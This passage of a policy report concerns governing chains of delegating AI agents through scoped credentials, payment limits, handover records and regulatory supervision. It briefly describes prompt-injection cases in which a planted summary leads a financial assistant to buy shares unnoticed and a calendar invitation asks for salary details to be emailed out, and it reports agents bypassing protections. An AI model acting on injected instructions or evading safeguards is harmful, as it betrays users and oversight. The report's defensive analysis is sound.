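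Prakash measured his tokens in a working system whose agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tokens added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086%, to a job that took nearly three seconds. Each handover made the token 340 to 380 bytes longer. He also tried 600 attacks of six kinds, and the system rejected all of them. He designed both the attacks and the defence, so a determined outsider might find an attack that works.

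More extensive checks take longer. Surapani and colleagues estimate that judging whether an action fits the task, its source and the whole chain could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 7 milliseconds each, 100 checks add less than a second to a job. At 200 milliseconds each, they add 20 seconds, which is tolerable when ordering parts but not when a customer is waiting on the phone.

Wrongly refusing legitimate work seems to be the bigger problem. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, agents could narrow the permissions they passed on, and in the worst case this blocked more than half of the required actions. If a system rejected every attack but also half the legitimate work, a purchasing department using it would soon give its agents full access again.

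### A permitted action for the wrong purpose

Even a perfect credential isn't enough to determine whether an agent is doing what the buyer wanted, because it contains only an account, an amount and a date. Following an instruction such as "Get the parts we need for the March order" also requires knowing the buyer's intentions, the company's habits and what is already in the warehouse.

Kolhe describes a demonstration by Unit 42 security researchers in which a financial assistant asked a research agent for market news. The research agent returned a summary with hidden instructions, and the assistant bought ten shares without its user noticing. Kolhe presents narrower tokens for sub-agents as part of the remedy, but narrowing the research agent's token would not have prevented the trade, because the assistant made it with a tool it was allowed to use.

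One response is to write more of the purpose into the permission. OAuth's standards body has already published an extension that can carry structured details of a transaction. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a flight to Tokyo. Its permission could specify the destination, the date, the user's own card and a maximum of $1,500, which leaves much less room for misuse than "may make payments". But if a language model turns the user's request into those fields, an attacker who can mislead the model may also get it to write a broader permission. Having the user confirm the fields, or choose from approved templates for common tasks, reduces that risk but takes some of the user's time.

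Software can also track where a request came from. In another of their examples, a user asks an assistant to summarise her meetings, and one invitation contains a request to email her salary details to an outside address. The software refuses because she gave permission only to read her calendar, and because the request to send an email came from an untrusted invitation. It doesn't have to recognise the text as an attack. However, only software that has access to the whole task can check where the request came from. The email service receives a valid token and an outside address, as it would for a message the user wanted to send.

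The service can ask a person to approve important actions. Surapani and colleagues want the request to show the action, the recipient, the amount and the sources that influenced it, because a bare "Allow this action?" gives the person little to judge. In the share-trading demonstration, a message on the user's phone about an order for ten shares would probably have been enough.

These methods narrow the gap between scope and purpose but don't close it. How much the remaining gap matters depends on the task. A hard limit caps the loss from a bad purchase at €10,000 even if nobody checks the purchase's purpose. For the hiring decision, testing B's rankings and having a person review them would do more than any limit on B's access.

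### What a law could require now

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be traceable and open to human oversight, but Surapani and colleagues stress that it doesn't prescribe how to design permissions. A law on delegation chains could likewise specify results. Naming a technology would be risky because OAuth 2.1, which MCP's login rules build on, was still a draft in August 2026.

For agents that spend money or take irreversible actions, existing technology is good enough for these duties:

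- Each agent gets its own credential with an expiry time, and no agent forwards its principal's credential.
- One total applies to all the payments for a task, and the company must enforce it in software instead of only displaying it. A separate bank account would be enough.
- Permission to pay doesn't include permission to delegate the payment unless the principal has agreed to that.
- The operator can stop its agents, and cancel the credentials they have passed on, within a fixed time. A service that can't check whether a permission is still valid refuses the request, as Bucci and Lu recommend.
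- A payment with an unknown outcome counts as spent.

Between companies, the fourth duty would rely mainly on short expiry times, because companies' systems don't yet reliably pass withdrawals on to each other. It is also too early to require proof that authority has narrowed when it passes between companies that name permissions differently, or proof that an agent has kept to the purpose of its instructions. A law could instead require human approval for the most serious actions in these cases.

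A limit would need careful wording. In Heng's first round of tests, the control had no effect because it counted entries in an internal ledger instead of the commands the teams ran, which numbered 22 to 67 against a limit of 20. A company could make the same mistake with a €10,000 limit if its software counted only orders while the agents also paid for delivery, currency exchange and cancelled purchases.

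## Recording a chain so that it can be reconstructed

When a limit fails, the manufacturer needs to find out which handover allowed the payment. Its bank statement shows only that €9,400 went to a supplier. To trace the payment back to the buyer's instruction, the manufacturer needs a record of each handover and a way to join records that several companies keep in separate systems.

### What one record has to hold

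Bucci and Lu want records to capture the basis for each action, since a log of final actions isn't enough. That means recording what authority the agent relied on, under what conditions, and where in the chain the decision to act was made. A single handover requires eight items. They are listed below for the purchase, assuming that it takes place on a Thursday morning and that A allowed B only to search.

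| Item | 1. Buyer to A | 2. A to B | 3. B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The buyer, through her staff account | Agent A and its operator | Agent B and its operator |
| To whom | Agent A and its operator | Agent B and its operator | Agent C and its operator |
| For whom | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Scope | Order and pay for these parts, up to €10,000, until Friday at 17:00 | Search and request quotes, no spending | One payment of €9,400 to the chosen supplier |
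| Instruction | "Reorder these parts for up to €10,000" | "Find a supplier with these parts in stock" | "Pay this invoice" |
| Time | 10:02 | 10:03 | 10:41 |
| Result | Parts on their way, 10:44 | Supplier found and paid, 10:43 | Paid, 10:42 |
| Previous record | None | Record 1 | Record 2 |

The fault is visible in the scope row, where B gave C permission to pay although A never let B spend anything. All three companies may have kept honest records, and the payment was within the buyer's limit. Without record 2, an investigator would see that the buyer allowed €10,000 and that €9,400 was paid, and would probably find nothing wrong.

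The record needs both the scope and the instruction because either can be wrong while the other is right. In the office experiments described earlier, supervisor agents often dropped a user's restriction when they first passed on the task. Only a comparison of the wording before and after the handover would reveal the omission. The result has to be added later, so each record consists of two entries. If the second entry never arrives, somebody should check whether the task is still running.

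Srinivasan proposed a legal duty of this kind in a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. Regulators would require a log at every handover between agents, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. Her main concern is evidence, since a court can't divide blame between companies without knowing what passed between their agents. She also wants each agent to have a verifiable identity, because a log is little use if nobody can tell whose agent it describes.

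Her list is a good minimum for showing what happened, but it leaves out the principal and the scope, so it wouldn't show whether an agent had permission. In the purchase, her log would show that C paid because B asked it to, but not necessarily that B had no authority to ask. Her list also includes the developer instead of the operator, the company that can look up the principal. A statute could easily fix both gaps.

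### What tracing software already does

Srinivasan suggests building on OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that developers use to follow a request through many programs. It records each step as a "span", which has a start time, an end time, its own ID and the ID of the step that led to it. All spans for one request share a trace ID, so software can collect them and rebuild the sequence. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets common names for the steps that agents take, such as creating another agent, so that tools from different vendors can read each other's traces.

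A company that already uses tracing software records each step's time, its link to the previous step, and usually much of its result. The software's record of a step, called a span, has no built-in field for the principal or the scope, but developers can add their own fields.

The bigger problem is that these tools are designed for finding faults, not for proving who authorised what. Many companies save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. One trace in 100 is enough to find a slow server, but there would be a 99% chance that the trace of the manufacturer's payment wasn't kept. Spans also have no signatures, so an operator could edit them afterwards. And when a request arrives from another company, the web standard for trace IDs allows the recipient to start a new trace. This is sensible if the recipient doesn't trust the sender, but it breaks the chain between the two companies.

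A regulator could therefore adopt the format, but it would need to ban sampling for the handovers it covers, require the missing fields, and require that the link be kept when a task arrives from outside.

### Joining records from different companies

Companies can join their records with a shared number or with links between neighbours. With a shared number, A assigns a number to the job, and B and C copy it into their records. An investigator can then ask each company for everything under that number, but she has to know which companies to ask. With links, C's record names B and points to B's record, which names A. She can start from the payment and ask one company at a time, but she can't get past a missing link. Using both methods takes almost no extra work.

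The link can be a hash of the previous record, like the hashes that tie an agent's tokens together. C then doesn't have to see A's instructions to B, and the hash would no longer match if B's operator later changed its record.

The agents' clocks also need to agree. If C's clock is two minutes slow, C's payment may seem to come before B's request. Finance has precise rules on this. A rule that the SEC proposed in November 2026 would require US firms to keep most of the clocks they use to record trading within 50 milliseconds of official time (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). Clocks used only for manual orders could be off by up to a second. That would probably be accurate enough for purchasing agents too, because most of their steps take at least a second.

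### What a signature proves

Suppose B's operator signs the request to pay €9,400, and C's operator signs a receipt for it. If B's operator later says it asked for €940, C's operator can produce the signed request. Security engineers call this non-repudiation, meaning that nobody can credibly deny having sent a message that carries their signature. Bucci and Lu add that a record's value as evidence also depends on how a company generates, protects and keeps it.

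The signature doesn't prove that the content is true. B could sign a statement that the buyer had approved the payment when she hadn't. If a planted instruction tricks B, its signature on the resulting request is still valid, and anyone who steals the operator's key can sign anything. The recorded time is also only the signer's claim, unless the other party adds its own timestamp.

Signatures also can't reveal that somebody left out a record. Numbering the records helps, because a jump from 501 to 503 is easy to spot. An operator could still renumber its log before handing it over, so it should regularly send a hash of the whole log to an outside party. Any later change to the hashed entries would then show.

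The program around the model, rather than the model itself, should write the record by copying messages as they pass. An article in Solicitors Journal warns that an agent may select, summarise or omit what a reviewer sees, and that its own explanation doesn't become independent evidence by appearing in a log. The record can still include the model's explanation of why it chose a supplier, labelled as the model's own. The payment service's record is even better evidence, because none of the agents controls it.

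### How small gaps add up

Suppose companies properly record 95% of handovers. If the errors are independent, the chance that every handover in a chain of *n* is properly recorded is 0.95ⁿ, which is 86% for three handovers and 60% for ten.

A handover is much less likely to go unrecorded if both sides are supposed to record it. If each side fails to do so 5% of the time, and the failures are independent, both fail 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), so at least one record exists for 99.75% of handovers.

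| Chance that a handover has a proper record | Complete chains of three | Complete chains of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 98% | 94% | 82% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 99.75% (two sides, 95% each) | 99% | 98% |

Recording errors are rarely independent in practice. A logging fault in one popular tool may spoil the record of every handover in some chains and leave other chains untouched. In the extreme case, where a chain's records either all succeed or all fail, 95% of chains are complete whatever their length. Shared faults also weaken the benefit of two-sided records, since the same fault can affect both sides.

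Dishonesty is worse than either kind of accident, because a company that has done something wrong has the most reason to lose the record. A law that accepts 95% overall could therefore miss most of the cases that matter. A better law would set a higher standard for large payments and irreversible actions, and treat a missing record as a breach in itself.

### One database for every order

The United States has built a central system for reconstructing chains of share orders, though not chains of agents. One broker may pass a customer's order to another, which splits it between several exchanges. Regulators used to piece together the order's path from separate systems, a process that the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls cumbersome and prone to error. In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges and FINRA, the body that oversees brokers, to create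 a single system, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). They reported that it was complete in July 2024.

Brokers and exchanges report each event in an order's life, including when they receive it, pass it on, change it, cancel it or complete the trade. Each firm uses its own order numbers, so when one firm sends an order to another, both report it and CAT matches the two reports. CAT repeats this along the chain and then gives the whole order a single ID, a method regulators call a "daisy chain".

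Firms have until 8:00 the next morning to report. They hear about errors by noon and have until 8:00 on the third day after the trade to correct them. Regulators get the corrected and linked data on the sixth day.

This process has worked fairly well. FINRA planned to keep its older system running until brokers' error rates in CAT averaged no more than 5% for reports as first submitted, and 2% after correction, over at least 180 days. In 2021, FINRA found that CAT met its standards and switched off the older system. These rates apply to reports rather than whole chains, so the table's 82% for chains of ten only roughly shows the effect of a 2% error rate. The gap between 5% and 2% is more instructive because it reflects that many first reports are wrong. A regime for agents would need the same quick feedback and time for corrections.

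CAT's main problem has been its cost. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. One reason is that the plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, and CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. At that volume, even the original 2025 budget works out at less than two dollars per million events, not counting what brokers spend on their own reporting. Each record costs very little, but nobody knows how many handovers agents make, so a government planning a similar database for them could misjudge the cost just as badly.

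The operators have since cut the budget to about $156 million for 2026. They may now delete data after three years, and they no longer link options market makers' quotes, which are extremely numerous. They have also stopped linking each day's orders provisionally before corrections arrive. CAT LLC, the company through which the exchanges and FINRA run the system, estimated that ending this step saves $2 million to $3 million a year. Regulators can still request provisional linking, at a cost of about $8,000 to $12,000 for one day's trading.

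On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed running CAT itself, with money from Congress. It aims to save more than $100 million a year while collecting substantially the same data (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Comments are due by 25 January 2027.

### Details that travel with the payment

In international payments, by contrast, the information travels with the money. In its Recommendation 16, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets global standards against money laundering, asks countries to require this. Countries can set a threshold of up to $1,000 or €1,000. For cross-border transfers above it, the sending bank has to include the names and account numbers of the payer and the payee, along with the payer's address or another identifying detail. Banks in the middle have to pass all of this on. The receiving bank needs a policy for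 transfers that arrive with details missing.

This lets a bank stop a suspicious payment before it goes through, which CAT can't do because its data is days old. But each bank depends on the ones before it to pass on the payment details. In 2009, the British bank Lloyds TSB agreed to forfeit $350 million after admitting that it had removed details from payment messages so that US banks' filters would not catch transfers linked to Iran and Sudan.

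Gaps can also arise when nobody is hiding anything. Banks sometimes settle a customer's payment through a separate transfer between themselves. Until November 2009, the standard message for those transfers had no fields for the customer, so intermediary banks could see only the other banks involved. A new message format then added them. Agents have the same problem today, because a request under the A2A protocol has no required field for the principal.

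New formats spread slowly. FATF extended the rule to crypto firms in 2019, and by mid-2025, 99 jurisdictions had passed the necessary laws or were passing them. FATF revised the whole recommendation in June 2025, and countries have until the end of 2030 to apply the changes.

In the purchase, the transfer would name the manufacturer and the supplier but none of the three agents. C could link the transfer to its handover record by putting a hash of that record in the transfer's free-text field. The field holds 140 characters in a standard euro transfer, and a common type of hash takes up 64. The bank wouldn't need to understand the hash, and the manufacturer could use it to find the right record months later.

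### Registers of subcontractors

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For services that support critical or important functions, the register also covers the subcontractors that matter for providing them. A direct supplier has rank 1, its subcontractor has rank 2, and so on, and each entry shows which company receives the service. The register therefore records a chain of standing contracts, not of individual tasks.

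In 2024, the European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets ran a voluntary trial in which about 1,000 firms submitted registers of their contracts. Only 6.5% of the registers they analysed passed all 116 data checks, even though the firms were regulated, had compliance staff and were describing contracts they had signed themselves. Half of the remaining registers failed fewer than five checks.

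The first compulsory round followed in April 2025. That November, the authorities used the registers to help name 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector, which brings those companies under direct EU oversight. The registers were evidently good enough to show which suppliers many firms share. Reconstructing a single chain is harder, because a few missing entries can make it impossible to follow, even though they would barely change a ranking of the largest suppliers.

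The trial suggests that regulators should test the record format for agents before penalties apply and give companies the software that will check their records. A register like DORA's could also list the companies whose agents regularly work together. It would show that agent A's operator has a contract with agent B's, but it wouldn't record individual requests, such as A asking B for a supplier at 10:03 on Thursday.

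### When the ledgers disagree

Synapse was an American company that connected financial apps to banks. People deposited money through an app, and a bank held it in an account that pooled many customers' money. The bank knew the total, but it relied largely on Synapse's ledger to know how much belonged to each person.

Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. In May, one of its main partner banks lost access to Synapse's systems and froze the accounts, and more than 100,000 people could not reach their money. The court appointed Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, to sort out the records. She reported in June that customers were owed about $265 million, while the banks held about $180 million. She estimated the shortfall at $65 million to $96 million. Deposit insurance did not cover it, because no bank had failed.

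Synapse, the banks and the apps all had records, but they didn't match, and the company that ran the main ledger was no longer there to explain it. Somebody needed to compare the ledgers while all the companies were still in business and the differences were small. Signatures and common formats alone would not have been enough.

The FDIC drew that conclusion in September 2024, when it proposed that banks keep records of who owns the money in such accounts and check them against the balances every day. A bank could have relied on another company's records only if it had direct and continuous access to them, including if that company went bankrupt.

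Agents could make this comparison after every task. When C finishes, C and B would exchange hashes of their records of the handover, and B and A would do the same. A mismatch would show up within seconds, while both companies still have the details and the payment may still be reversible. This check is probably more useful than any central archive, and it doesn't require sending anything to a regulator.

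### Central storage or records on demand

Under the older American system for trading data, regulators ask brokers for trades in a particular share, and the brokers send them back in a standard format that includes customers' names. This costs far less than storing everything centrally, but it covers only completed trades, so regulators can't see cancelled orders or how an order reached the exchange. The SEC built CAT to fill those gaps.

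CAT originally had to collect customers' social security numbers, names, addresses and dates of birth. Critics saw the database as a target for hackers and a form of government surveillance, and the head of the American Securities Association, an industry group, called it a "honeypot". The SEC removed these collection requirements in stages between 2020 and January 2026. A broker now turns a customer's social security number into a code, and a separate part of CAT turns that into a second code. Regulators can use the second code to follow one customer across several brokers, but they have to ask a broker for the customer's name.

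The codes are controversial too. Some firms think regulators should not be able to follow a customer across brokers. Others want to keep the codes, because without them regulators would send many more requests. The codes also work less well for foreign customers, who may use different identity documents with different brokers and end up with several codes.

Agents' records would be more sensitive than share orders. B's records show which suppliers it contacts, what they charge and which other agents it depends on, all useful to a competitor. In the hiring example, the instruction to B includes 300 CVs. A central database of such records would be a much more attractive target for hackers than CAT, and removing the names wouldn't help much, since the rest of a CV identifies its owner.

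It therefore seems best for operators to keep the records themselves. B's operator could store a hash of the 300 CVs instead of another copy, while the manufacturer keeps the originals. A short item such as "€9,400" needs a random number added before hashing, because otherwise anyone could hash likely amounts until one matched.

Records on demand have an obvious weakness: a company can stall, delete them or go bankrupt. Three rules would reduce the risk:

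- **A deadline.** For domestic transfers, Recommendation 16 has long let banks send just an account number or a reference if they can supply the other details within three business days. Operators could have the same three days.
- **Copies on both sides.** If B's operator disappears, A's operator still has record 2 and C's still has record 3, each with B's signature. Two neighbours that fail together would still leave a gap.
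- **A minimum period.** Under the AI Act, providers and deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. An overpayment might not come to light until a yearly audit, so CAT's three years would be a better model for payments. CVs should go sooner, because privacy law limits how long companies may keep them.

Asking one company at a time suits an investigation that starts from a known payment. It works poorly for finding a thief who takes €600 from each of 1,000 manufacturers, because each operator sees only a few small losses. To find such thefts, a regulator could centrally collect a few fields, such as the operators' names, the amount and the recipient's account, and only for payments above a few hundred euros. Even this would reveal who does business with whom, so it is hard to justify unless an authority has the staff to search the data, as one might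 for purchases. The hiring chain has no comparable set of harmless fields, so its records should stay with the companies until somebody complains.

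## Supervising chains across companies and borders

If companies keep the records of their own handovers, an outside authority has to check that the records exist, that the limits work and that each operator can stop its agents. The authority would spend most of its time inspecting companies' controls, reconstructing a sample of chains and investigating incidents. Occasionally it would order a company to withdraw an agent's access.

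### Inspections, investigations and orders

An inspector visiting C's operator could read its written limits, but would learn more by trying to break them. She could send C a request for €12,000 with permission for only €10,000, or cancel a test credential and see whether C still pays. Knight Capital's $2 million limit might have passed a review of written limits, but this kind of test would have shown that it wasn't connected to anything that enforced it.

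National authorities in the EU have strong powers to inspect products. Gardhouse and colleagues list unannounced visits, access to documentation and, under certain conditions, source code, and the right to obtain product samples and take them apart. But the AI Act gives inspectors less to enforce against deployers, the companies that use an agent, than against its provider. Providers of high-risk systems must specify ways for people to oversee them, while deployers have only a weak duty to put those measures in place. If A's provider recommended reviewing every rejected job applicant a second time and the manufacturer never arranged it, the manufacturer might not have broken the Act.

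The Act requires providers to report a serious incident once they can establish a causal link to their system, but that link is hard to establish when several companies' agents contributed to the harm. Providers must then investigate, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no specific requirement to report the result. Under chain rules, the reporting deadline should start when a company learns of the loss, and every operator in the chain should have to submit its findings. The authority could then compare the accounts, which no single company can do.

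Suppose the investigators find that B regularly passes on permission to pay that it never received. Shutting B down would stop this but would also interrupt work for all B's other customers. A narrower order could let B keep searching for suppliers while banning it from arranging payments. If B's operator ignored the order, the authority could turn to the services that accept B's requests. EU market surveillance law already lets authorities, in some circumstances, ask online services to restrict access to the interface customers use to reach an AI system. An urgent order of this kind should lapse after a few days unless the authority confirms it, because a small operator cut off by mistake could go out of business before its appeal is heard.

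### A sampling exercise

The numbers in this example are invented. An authority samples 400 payments that agents made in one month, 200 above €5,000 and 200 below. It takes them from banks' records because operators, if they chose the chains themselves, would pick well-documented ones. It starts with the operator of the agent that paid, then asks each operator along the chain for its records, giving each three working days to answer. For simplicity, every chain has three handovers.

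| Result | Payments above €5,000 | Smaller payments |
|---|---|---|
| Chains rebuilt completely | 192 of 200 (96%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Handovers with a proper record | 590 of 600 | 540 of 600 |
| Recorded handovers beyond scope | 18 | 27 |
| Share beyond scope if every unrecorded handover was fine | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Share beyond scope if no unrecorded handover was fine | 4.7% | 14.5% |

The **share of chains rebuilt** was 88% in the sample (352 of 400), but the authority had deliberately oversampled large payments. If these make up only 5% of all payments by agents, the best estimate for the whole market is 81%, plus or minus about five percentage points. A rise to 84% the following year could easily be chance.

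A handover is **beyond scope** if an agent passes on more authority than it has, as B did when it let C pay. The regulator should publish the full range for the share of handovers beyond scope, which is 4.5% to 14.5% for smaller payments. Otherwise a company could improve its score by losing the records of its worst handovers.

Records alone can't reliably show the **time to withdraw authority**, so the regulator has to test it. It could set up 50 chains that each make €1 purchases, withdraw the first permission in each and measure how long the last agent can keep buying. Suppose 45 chains stop within five minutes and five are still buying a day later. The share that stopped within the legal deadline, here 90%, is a better measure than the median time, which would be at most five minutes despite five failures that could each empty an account.

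The authority should also count the legitimate requests that companies' controls block, because otherwise a company could get a perfect score for scope by blocking half of its agents' work.

A bank can pick out agents' payments only if operators label them, so the sample may miss the least careful operators. It will also usually miss rare crimes. If one chain in 10,000 involves a theft, a sample of 400 has about a 4% chance of including one. Complaints and banks' fraud reports are much better ways to find these crimes. For hiring, there may be no payment to start from, so the authority would sample rejected applicants and work back from the employer.

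Checking the records at two hours per chain would take 800 hours, roughly half a year's work for one person. Inspections and investigations would need many more people.

### The EU AI Office's staff

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Gardhouse and colleagues put its staff at 125 in late 2025, against a goal of 140. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the office later reached 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. The trade news site Forkast put the total at roughly 165 for August 2026.

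The EU unit that enforces the rules on the most advanced AI models had 36 people when its powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act overall. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

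Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the duties of companies releasing new general-purpose models had already applied for a year, but the office couldn't enforce them. It can now demand documents, test models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Forkast reports that the office sent formal questions to more than 30 model providers on 29 August and had issued no fines by early September.

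The EU AI Office struggles to recruit partly because of pay. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, base salaries for senior technical staff are $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. METR pays $200,000 to $340,000 and has about 30 staff for a narrower task, testing models for dangerous behaviour by agents. The AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

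Supervising chains might be easier to staff than testing models, because much of the work resembles auditing. People can compare two permissions and notice a missing record without knowing how to train a frontier model. But regulators would still need to find these people, and giving the job to the existing safety unit would take staff from work that is already understaffed.

### Sector regulators or a single authority

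One chain can already fall under several supervisors in the EU. Since the July 2026 amendments, the AI Office has generally supervised systems whose provider also built the underlying model, while national authorities handle most other high-risk systems. In the hiring example, A could come under the AI Office, and B and C under authorities in two different countries. The AI Office also needs national authorities' help to use physical coercion, such as forced entry to a company's premises. Germany's draft law proposed 100 staff for its national body, but many governments were still deciding on theirs when Gardhouse and colleagues wrote.

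The UK instead relies on its existing regulators, whose main advantage is that they know what harm looks like in their own fields. For example, SCL's *When AI Acts* reports that the consumer and competition regulator worries about agents steering shoppers towards whatever benefits a business, and about competing firms' agents coordinating. A data-protection inspector reading the same records might miss both problems. Sector regulators can also judge whether a permission was sensible, and some of them can take away a firm's licence.

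Sector regulators may each see only one part of a chain. A financial regulator could examine C's payment without learning that B was never supposed to arrange it, and no sector regulator oversees how a manufacturer buys bolts. A single AI authority could follow the whole chain and set one format for records, but it would have to judge what agents should be allowed to do in dozens of industries.

A division of labour seems better than either. Sector regulators would decide what agents may do in their fields and impose penalties, while a shared technical team would maintain the record format, run the sampling exercise and rebuild chains on request. As a similar first step, Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already file under the AI Act. Somebody would still need to cover businesses that no sector regulator supervises,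 and the shared team could do so where large payments are involved.

### What governments have begun

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework describes three ways to combine agents: in sequence, under a supervisor, or as a "swarm" whose members work at the same time and hand tasks to each other. It notes that splitting work among specialised agents lets a company give each one narrower permissions. It also recommends human approval for steps such as irreversible actions, but acknowledges that people can't continuously watch everything agents do at scale.

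The May version added the risks of several agents interacting and distinguished more clearly between companies that provide agent platforms and those that build products on them. It also suggests monitoring how often people overrule an agent and how long they take to respond. An inspector could use these figures to spot a buyer who approves requests without reviewing them. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the new case studies include agents supplied by other companies. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

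In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, changed its position on AI agents within months. In February its head still regarded them as a future concern (Hersey (2026), *Agentic AI a future problem, says UK data protection commissioner*). By August the ICO was monitoring hacking incidents that involved OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Reuters. On 8 October it announced that it had made enquiries to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and uses of agents (Stan (2026), *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). Some agents had reportedly bypassed protections or used unauthorised channels.

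That day the ICO also opened a call for evidence, which closed on 20 November. Rijo (2026) counts 30 requests in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*. Several cover things a chain-based regime would need. The ICO asked about logs that identify the agent behind each action and reveal tampering, and about audit trails showing what an agent did and with whose data. It also asked what developers should tell deployers to make clear which company is the controller and which is the processor.

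Rijo (2026) explains in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the ICO's call for evidence creates no new duties, but the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The ICO will take that code into account when it enforces the law. Existing law still applies, and the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* states that organisations remain responsible for how their agents use personal information.

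| Measure | Legal force in December 2026 | What it covers in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding, with enforcement since August 2026 | The model behind an agent |
| GDPR, sub-processors | Binding | Companies that receive personal data |
| UK regulators' joint statement | Explains existing law | Firms that supply or use consumers' agents |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary guidance | Each agent's permissions, and responsibilities between companies |
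| ICO's call for evidence | None, but feeds a statutory code | Logs, identities and roles where agents use personal data |
| Senator Warner's bill | None unless it becomes law | The user's consent before an agent passes her authority to another company's agent |

None of these measures requires companies to record every handover. No official trial seems to have tested such a requirement between unrelated companies yet, and NIST's planned demonstration of identity standards starts with agents inside one organisation.

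### Agents on private computers

Most supervision depends on a company that will respond to the authority. When there is no such company, the authority can try to act through a chokepoint, a service that many agents have to use, such as a bank, a cloud host or a large online platform.

Anyone can download a capable model and run an agent at home. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, give the example of a small desktop computer running a model with 27 billion parameters, which no cloud host would see. The owner can also change the agent's behavior within hours by editing freely available software, so certifying each version would be impractical. The Dutch data-protection regulator has warned people against using OpenClaw, an agent of this kind.

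Banks are the most useful chokepoint because an agent needs an account to pay in ordinary money, and the bank knows who holds the account. Large platforms are less useful because they often can't tell an agent from its owner. A platform under pressure to find agents would probably demand more proof of identity from everybody. It might also use the rule to justify blocking independent agents and promoting its own. People who run an agent at home to keep their data private would lose the most.

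An authority can mostly leave private agents alone while they work only for their owners. Duties could begin when a private agent asks a company's agent to make a large payment or do something irreversible. The company would have to find out who the private agent acts for, and refuse the task if it can't.

### Agents without an owner anyone can find or command

Hu and Rong distinguish two problems that can occur together. Sometimes nobody can identify the person behind an agent. In other cases the person is known but can't change or stop the program. They compare the second problem to Tornado Cash, a service for making cryptocurrency payments harder to trace. A court sentenced one of its founders to more than five years in prison, but the software kept running on the Ethereum blockchain.

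Some agents already come close to this. In an experiment called Spore.fun, each agent issues its own digital token, pays for its own computing and creates offspring when the market value of its token passes a threshold. Such agents can rent computers through open markets, with hardware protection that hides the program even from the machine's administrator. Pressuring ordinary cloud hosts therefore has little effect on them, and ordering hosts to inspect customers' programs would expose many businesses' data without reaching these agents.

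Money is a better chokepoint, though an incomplete one. An agent with cryptocurrency can buy computing or pay other agents that accept it, but to pay the parts supplier in euros, it generally needs a company that exchanges cryptocurrency for euros. If a company accepts a task from an agent with no identifiable principal, a law could hold the company responsible for the task as if it were the principal. This wouldn't stop the agent, but few companies would want to work for it. Companies would also turn away some people with good reasons for staying anonymous, so the rule should apply only to large payments and irreversible actions.

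Hu and Rong would build limits into the infrastructure, so that forbidden actions are impossible even if nobody can be held responsible for them. They recognise that this gives great power to whoever designs the infrastructure, and want its rules to be transparent and open to challenge. However, developers who dislike the limits can build another network without them, and the rules then work only if banks and shops refuse to deal with that network.

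### Sub-agents abroad

Suppose C's operator has no office or money in the EU and is in a country whose authorities won't help. The AI Act can apply to foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, but regulators would struggle to collect a fine from this operator. 虎嗅网's *从管模型到管行为* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Brookings Institution article, treats crossing borders as a built-in feature of agents and recommends writing the jurisdiction into the permission. The buyer's permission could then limit the task to operators registered in the EU.

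If a permission limits where agents may be located, software can check each handover against a registry of operators, provided the law defines where an agent is. The operator's legal seat is a better test than the location of its computers, which can change during a task. If a permission has no such limit, the law could hold the last operator within its reach responsible for everything further down the chain, as the EU's trading rules hold a bank responsible for its client's clients. That operator would then have a strong reason to get a deposit from the next operator, or to choose a different agent.

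Banks can block payments to a foreign operator, and platforms can refuse its agents. Neither measure would help much against an agent that ranks CVs, since it may already have the data. Blocking also hurts honest foreign companies, especially small ones, and gives domestic providers an unearned advantage. An operator abroad could instead appoint a representative in the EU who can produce its records and has insurance to cover the operator's debts. Obtaining those records may send personal data across borders, so the authority should ask for names and instructions only after it has found which handover went wrong.

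### Small firms

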